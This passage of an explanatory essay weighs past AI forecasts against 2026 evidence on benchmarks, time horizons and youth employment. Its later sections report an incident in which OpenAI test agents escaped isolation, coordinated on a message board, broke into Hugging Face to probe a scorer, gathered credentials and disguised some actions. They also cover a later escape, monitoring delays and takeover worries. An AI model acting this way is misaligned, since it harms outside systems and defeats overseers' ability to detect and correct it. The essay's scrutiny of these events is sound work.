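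In 2011 DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg made a more careful forecast, giving a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. Bostrom was more cautious than Legg, and he greatly underestimated how fast Go programs would improve. In *Superintelligence* he wrote that they might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at the same rate. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years after the book came out.

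### Milestones from the 2016 survey

Grace and her colleagues also asked when machines would reach 32 narrower milestones, so the researchers' judgement can be checked before 2061. The researchers expected machines to reach 20 of the 32 within ten years. The results for five of them have been very uneven.

| Milestone | Year of 50% chance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | In 2019 the program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker |
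| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Missed; laboratory robots were folding clothes by 2024, but slowly |
| Write a school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | In 2023 GPT-4 got the top grade in an American history exam that includes essays |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | In 2025 a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest; the best student had scored 90 |
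| Routinely devise and prove publishable theorems | 2059 | OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an AI model in October 2026 |

OpenAI and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported the results for their own models. DeepSeek used a contest that was almost a year old, so its model might have seen some solutions in training. OpenAI included proofs that a computer can check with many of its 722 manuscripts, but warned that the others could contain errors. It is not yet clear whether journals will accept the manuscripts. Even so, the researchers' forecasts for mathematics were probably wrong by decades.

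The 2016 survey respondents were too optimistic about how soon machines would fold laundry. Hans Moravec had observed in the 1980s that it is easier to make computers reason as well as adults than to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old. Most of the respondents knew far more about machine learning than he had, but they seem to have expected seeing and moving to be easier than reasoning.

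### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation in California, measures progress on a continuous scale rather than by separate milestones, using what it calls a model's *time horizon*. METR first times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, that take them from a few seconds to many hours, and then has an AI system attempt the same tasks. Systems usually succeed at the short tasks and fail at the long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the system succeeds half the time.

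A simple version of the curve looks like this. If a task takes a person time *t* and the system's time horizon is *h*, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *b* is a number that describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The hours are always a person's hours. A system with a horizon of four hours might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes, or fail at it in ten minutes.

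| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its current test set has too few long tasks.

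The horizon grew at least 270-fold in the three years from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, doubling about every four and a half months. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives an average doubling time of about seven months since 2019, so progress seems to have sped up. Musk's phrase "close to exponential" describes this series well, although the series begins five years after he wrote.

An employer could not rely on a system with a 16-hour horizon to work alone for two working days, because it would fail at half the tasks of that length. Assuming for simplicity that *b* is 1, it would succeed 80% of the time at four-hour tasks, and 99% of the time only at tasks of about ten minutes. Real systems do not follow the curve exactly, especially at the extremes.

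*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also points out that people routinely sustain projects for months, so on this measure AI is still behind but catching up. METR's main series covers software and research engineering, where a computer can often check the answer, and provides little evidence about AI's ability to negotiate a contract or run a school.

### Scores on tests

AI scores have also risen quickly on ARC-AGI-3, a test the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 to measure how well a system copes with something new. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. People can solve all of them. The best AI model at its release scored 0.50%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July.

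The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that, at its launch on 3 September, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and helps manage what it remembers. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, while the other used memory features designed by OpenAI. The lower score is therefore the right one for comparing Astra with its rivals, though the higher one is a better guide to what a model can do with software that suits it.

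These results weaken the objection that language models only recombine what they have read, since the games were meant to be unfamiliar. They do not show that Astra has general intelligence, and the foundation says it is not claiming that. Office jobs seldom have the fixed rules and definite end that a game has.

The second test, FrontierMath Tier 4, contains problems that professional mathematicians wrote to be as hard as research. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. Epoch then found errors in 42% of the problems across all FrontierMath tiers, and in June 2026 it published a corrected version with 43 problems in the top tier. Astra solved 42 of these and later the last one. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that Epoch now considers the tier too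 easy to be informative.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a one-year gain of 67.3 percentage points on SWE-bench, a test of repairing software, from Stanford University's AI Index. In February 2026 OpenAI examined a widely used version of the test and found that models had seen some of the problems during training, which can raise their scores, and that many of its checks rejected correct repairs, which can lower them. Astra's results on mathematics and unfamiliar games are harder to dismiss, but any single score is weak evidence.

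### Faster, better, at how many tasks

The record supports some parts of the warning much better than others.

Machines are clearly faster at the intellectual tasks they can do. A language model writes thousands of words a minute, many times faster than people can read them. How much time this saves depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a job takes a person four hours, and a model does it in 20 minutes but succeeds only half the time. Someone needs an hour to check the result, and has to do the whole job if it is wrong. The average time is then 20 minutes plus one hour plus half of four hours, or three hours and 20 minutes, which saves only 40 minutes even though the model is twelve times faster. With a success rate of 80%, the average falls to two hours and eight minutes, so at this stage a more reliable model would save far more time than a quicker one.

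Whether machines are better than people depends on the subject. The best now beat nearly everyone at competition mathematics, but the evidence on judgement is newer and weaker. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a comparison of how well Claude models and human researchers make decisions in AI research. Models released in 2025 did better than the researchers 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Jack Clark, one of the comparison's authors, co-founded Anthropic, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

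In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues ran an outside test of longer work. They gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they fit the pattern in METR's curve, since an open-ended project has many more chances to go wrong than a test question.

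OpenAI describes its systems similarly. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. OpenAI has an incentive to make its research sound advanced, so these admissions are more credible than the announcement.

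The claim about *most kinds of intellectual work* is harder to settle. One general model can now attempt a legal letter, a program and a proof, which no system could do in 2014, but people cannot yet rely on it to do most jobs from beginning to end. The tests described here also measure little of what else a job involves. A person who drafts contracts, for example, remembers what the client wanted last year, notices that a colleague is worried and knows when to refuse an instruction.

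Twelve years after Hawking's article, machines do not out-think people in every area, and anyone who took "soon" to mean ten years was wrong. But most of the speakers meant decades, and several of those decades have not yet passed. Progress in reasoning has been fast compared with what specialists expected in 2016. The median respondent to AI Impacts' survey that year gave a 1% chance that machines would be able to do an AI researcher's job within 20 years. In May 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028.

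Clark's forecast is close to Good's intelligence explosion, for which there is still little evidence. The same paper reports that Anthropic's researchers thought Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but adds that this is probably an overestimate. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman accepts that some systems can propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at making further changes. He denies that this demonstrates a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. He is right about what has been demonstrated, since a program can improve itself for a while and then run out of improvements it can find.

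### Forecasts in late 2026

Researchers' forecasts have moved earlier since 2019. Grace has now led four rounds of her survey. The combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI, still under the strict definition, was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the 2022 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported that it moved up to 2047 in the 2023 survey, after ChatGPT's release.

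AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, the forecast date is now 2042. The expected wait has shrunk from 45 years to 18 in eight years. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and lasting loss of power rose from 5% in 2023 to 10%.

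The researchers gave these answers in December 2024, before any model in METR's table except GPT-4 was released, so the answers were already old when they were published. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and people at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because they now publish less. The old contradiction also remains, because researchers who estimated when machines could do all occupations gave 2098, 56 years later than the date for all tasks.

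| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Clark (May 2026) | An AI system able to build its own successor | 60% chance by the end of 2028 |
| AI Impacts (asked in December 2024) | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% chance by 2042 |
| AI Impacts (asked in December 2024) | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 50% chance by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (2026) | AGI | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
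| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (2026) | AGI | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

The Forecasting Research Institute published its figures in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. The institute counts a system as AGI only if it is better than nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical.

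The experts' date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, so their date without that condition would be later. They gave a median chance of 80% that most of the panel would agree AGI existed by 2100. Half of that is roughly a 40% chance by 2050, which implies an even chance some years later. The institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

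The AI Futures Project, a small group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster change, but its dates have moved back and forth. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The group counts coding as automated when the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give up using AI to write code. By August 2026 the group's dates had moved slightly earlier again, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists a further update from November, whose title includes "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

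Part of the spread in forecasts comes from definitions. A company could automate its programming decades before machines can do every occupation, so forecasts of 2028 for the first and 2098 for the second could both be right. But people also disagree about whether automated programming would quickly lead to everything else. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 had predicted the events of 2025 about as well as people who expected it later, so accuracy about next year's test scores does not seem to show whose forecasts for the following decades are right.

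The website Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian account of the poll, reports that 22.3% said artificial general intelligence (AGI) already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Yet 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small and may not be typical, but this disagreement over whether AGI already exists makes a consensus on its arrival date unlikely.

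### Which forecasts have failed

Musk's ten years ended in November 2024 without the serious danger he expected, unless his words are read so loosely that they no longer amount to a forecast. The researchers of 2016 underestimated how long machines would need to learn to do laundry, and overestimated the time needed for the Putnam contest by about 25 years. Bostrom's estimate of a decade for Go was also far too long.

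Some cautious forecasts have held up. None of the Fellows in Etzioni's poll expected superintelligence within ten years, and it had not arrived when that period ended in March 2026. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2022, and Grace's gave it 10% by 2025 on her stricter definition. It did not arrive by either date, as one should usually expect of an event with a 10% chance, though a single outcome is weak evidence of whether 10% was the right figure.

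It is too early to judge the forecasts for the main dates, 2040 and 2061, Gates and Altman's expectation that superhuman machines were decades away, or Ng and Brooks's estimates of hundreds of years. Events could refute the estimates of hundreds of years long before they could confirm them. Machines that learn unfamiliar games and solve research problems have made a wait of centuries look much less likely than it did in 2015, though problems with reliability or physical skill could still cause a long delay.

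Kurzweil's forecast will be among the first to reach its deadline. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges in five-minute typed conversations took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor requires two-hour interviews and runs until the end of 2029.

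## Whether faster machines displace people or slip out of control

Machines can take people's jobs or act against their makers' wishes before they out-think people at everything. The leaders who gave the warning feared both, and by late 2026 researchers had some evidence on each.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

Wozniak expected companies to get rid of slow humans, and Gates expected machines to take over many jobs decades before they became dangerous. Gates also said in January 2015 that job losses would not be a dramatic problem within ten years, and that prediction has held up.

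The most detailed American evidence comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, tracked 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that used the payroll company ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations in five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect, then compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

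Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three, so employment in the exposed groups fell by about 19% relative to the others. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and it grew by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do a task for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where they mostly use it as a helper. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks more easily than knowledge from experience. If so, Wozniak was wrong about who would go first. Companies seem to be doing without beginners, whether quick or slow,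 rather than the managers he expected to fall behind their machines.

### Whether AI is the cause

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. The main rival explanation is remote work. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, so something else must have started it. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that companies are less likely to hire new graduates for jobs that people can do from home, presumably because beginners are harder to train remotely. It also found that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among young graduates.

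The payroll study tests this explanation using firms whose records go back to 2018. At these firms, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for how much people in each occupation work from home reduces the gap only to 15 points, while adjusting for the share of workers with a college degree reduces it to nine. Adjusting for both, and for interest rates, leaves a gap of eight points, which is small enough to be due to chance.

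The effect of education is hard to interpret. Something unrelated to AI may have hurt graduates in particular, or AI may be doing the work graduates used to start with. Many of the occupations most exposed to language models also require a degree, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect along with other influences.

The same data partly support Deming's point about timing, because exposed and less exposed jobs had already diverged during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues reply that the exposed jobs were back to roughly their earlier relative position by November 2022 and have since fallen well below it. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the study, think it is a mistake to blame AI. In September, *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (Hale, 2026) reported on a further analysis that found AI was not the main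 or only cause of graduate unemployment, which leaves open whether it was one of several causes.

Studies from other countries do not settle the matter:

- **Germany:** The number of full-time workers aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations fell by 14% from the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000, according to the ifo Institute. Total employment in the most exposed occupations grew by 1.8%. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports these figures.
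- **France:** Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people fell more in exposed occupations, but that total employment at firms using AI heavily did not differ significantly from that at other firms.
- **Canada:** The hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure, and only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI might replace. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* gives the details.
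- **European Union:** The share of newly hired people aged 15 to 29 who went into occupations that use AI heavily rose from 27.7% in 2019 to 30.3% in 2025, according to an EU agency whose study Infobae also covers.

The German and American studies, which found large gaps, covered people in their early twenties. The Canadian and EU studies covered a much wider age range, which could hide a fall among people looking for their first proper job.

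### What employers report

The OECD surveyed more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries. According to Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru*, a Serbian report on the results, 11% of employers that used AI had cut staff in the previous year and 39% had added some. Of those that cut staff, 9% said AI was the main reason, which is about 1% of employers using AI. This suggests that employers rarely dismiss staff because of AI, but the 11% would not include a firm that grew while it stopped recruiting graduates.

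When employers do cut jobs, beginners seem to be hit harder. Among employers that had made cuts in which AI played a part, 47% said people early in their careers had been hit harder than experienced staff, and 9% said the opposite. Kurir also reports that 71% of employers using AI expected it not to change their total number of staff over the next year, while 19% expected an increase and 9% a decrease.

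None of this research follows a particular job from a person to a machine. "Exposure" mostly measures what AI could do in an occupation, and a firm may never use it that way. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not can mislead, because the adopters may have been growing or shrinking for other reasons. The figures also describe the effects of systems that still need a lot of supervision, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if machines could do most jobs from start to finish.

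### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have and meant to keep the agents cut off from the internet and, in these tests, from one another. The agents got around both restrictions. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, as the company acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

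Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated independently. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which no person had ordered.

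The agents apparently wanted to pass a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents soon found a way to produce the required answers by cheating, but their messages show that they expected the automated scorer to reject those answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were trying to defeat, so the attack did not help them.

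OpenAI compares this to the boat-racing program that went in circles to collect points. But the boat harmed nobody, and the agents of 2026 showed more of the behaviour that Bostrom predicted. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected login details and access that the group might use for almost any purpose. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, agents had disguised some of their recorded actions, though only on a small scale and to mislead the scorer, not people. Many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but carried on, while a few refused to take part.

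The known damage was limited. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets connected with such tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

The independent investigation was limited too. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at a single week. They took no payment from OpenAI and reported that it had removed nothing important without their disclosing it. But they did not check OpenAI's own report, so the public must rely mainly on the company's account of what happened before and after that week.

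### Other laboratories

Other companies besides OpenAI had this problem. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported in August that agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during security tests. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) adds Meta and cites a British government study in which agents acted without permission on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. METR has documented 44 incidents at major developers, ranging from faked results to escapes from test environments, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

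Other reported figures are much larger. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that AI companies and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing but had made only 27 cases public. No court has tested the claim, and IBTimes UK points out that it does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI replied that every large AI developer faces such risks.

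These totals are not comparable, because an "incident" may be anything from a suspicious request to a break-in. A rate such as 10 in 122 is more useful, though it depends heavily on what the agents had to do and how well the testers confined them.

Some people have begun to suspect AI without evidence. When computer failures hit US airlines, a bank and Microsoft in November, the homeland security secretary repeated an unnamed contact's suspicion that superintelligence was responsible. Investigations pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

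### Two readings of the same events

The cases show that AI agents can act outside their instructions for days, in ways their owners did not foresee, but not that the agents out-think their makers in general. The agents in July spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist, and they got in one another's way. One hesitated to attack a system without permission, then went ahead when another agent wrote "GO".

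OpenAI shut down the remaining test runs once it understood what was happening, so the cases don't show that such systems are unstoppable either. But people can stop a system only after they notice what it is doing. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the agents had begun running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, even though the agents had made little effort to hide from people.

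That worries Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators. Writing for herself in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she judged that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company within another six months. They could then weaken the company's security and bring newer, more capable models into the group. Her percentage is an impression, because nobody knows how hard the remaining steps would be. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic similarly warned that such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months.

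Others think OpenAI failed to secure its laboratory. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practice would have prevented the incident. She thinks talk of rogue machines helps OpenAI avoid responsibility and makes its products look powerful. Security researchers quoted in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* said that the attack was noisy and used old techniques, and that someone should have stopped it.

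OpenAI's own account gives this second group plenty of support. An internal team had noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how much this mattered. OpenAI also says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It made this claim after studying the attack, so the claim is weaker evidence than a successful warning would have been.

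Both groups can be right, because poor security explains how the agents got out but not why so many of them tried. The warning never depended on good security, and Bostrom thought an owner's carelessness was one way people might lose control. But if ordinary precautions reliably contain such agents, this is a familiar engineering problem. It is easy to cut a test computer off from the internet, but a company that sells agents to order supplies or repair websites has to give them some outside connection.

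A person's view of the machines also does not determine which remedy they favour. Gary Marcus has long been sceptical of current AI, yet in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* he wants the industry to slow down or pause, and thinks only legal liability will make it do so.

### Evidence that could decide between them

If the July attack was mainly a security failure, such incidents should become rare as companies improve their defences, even as models get more capable. One early case is evidence against this. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run escaped again and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours before people intervened. A count of escapes per thousand runs, using the same definition at every company, would be far more informative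 than another single case.

Outsiders could also repeat the test with normal safeguards in place. OpenAI says that the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT can make a model more than a hundred times less likely to attack computer systems during the same test. That would reduce 700 attackers to seven if the agents acted independently, but in July they did not. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, so a few agents that find a way out may be enough to get the rest to join them.

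Evidence about the cause is the hardest to get. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication became more common during one training run that contributed to the main model involved. If training on difficult tasks regularly produces this behaviour, tighter security will not remove it, and people who think the warning has been confirmed will have a much stronger case. That case would be stronger still if agents began to deceive human reviewers as they tried to deceive the scorer.

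To find out, researchers need to run the models themselves and examine their training data. METR has asked companies to allow this, and in November OpenAI announced a pilot programme that gives such access to METR and three other organisations. Inc. Russia reported that Apollo Research, one of the three, will look for signs that models sabotage work or hide their behaviour, but only in models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can still withhold material.
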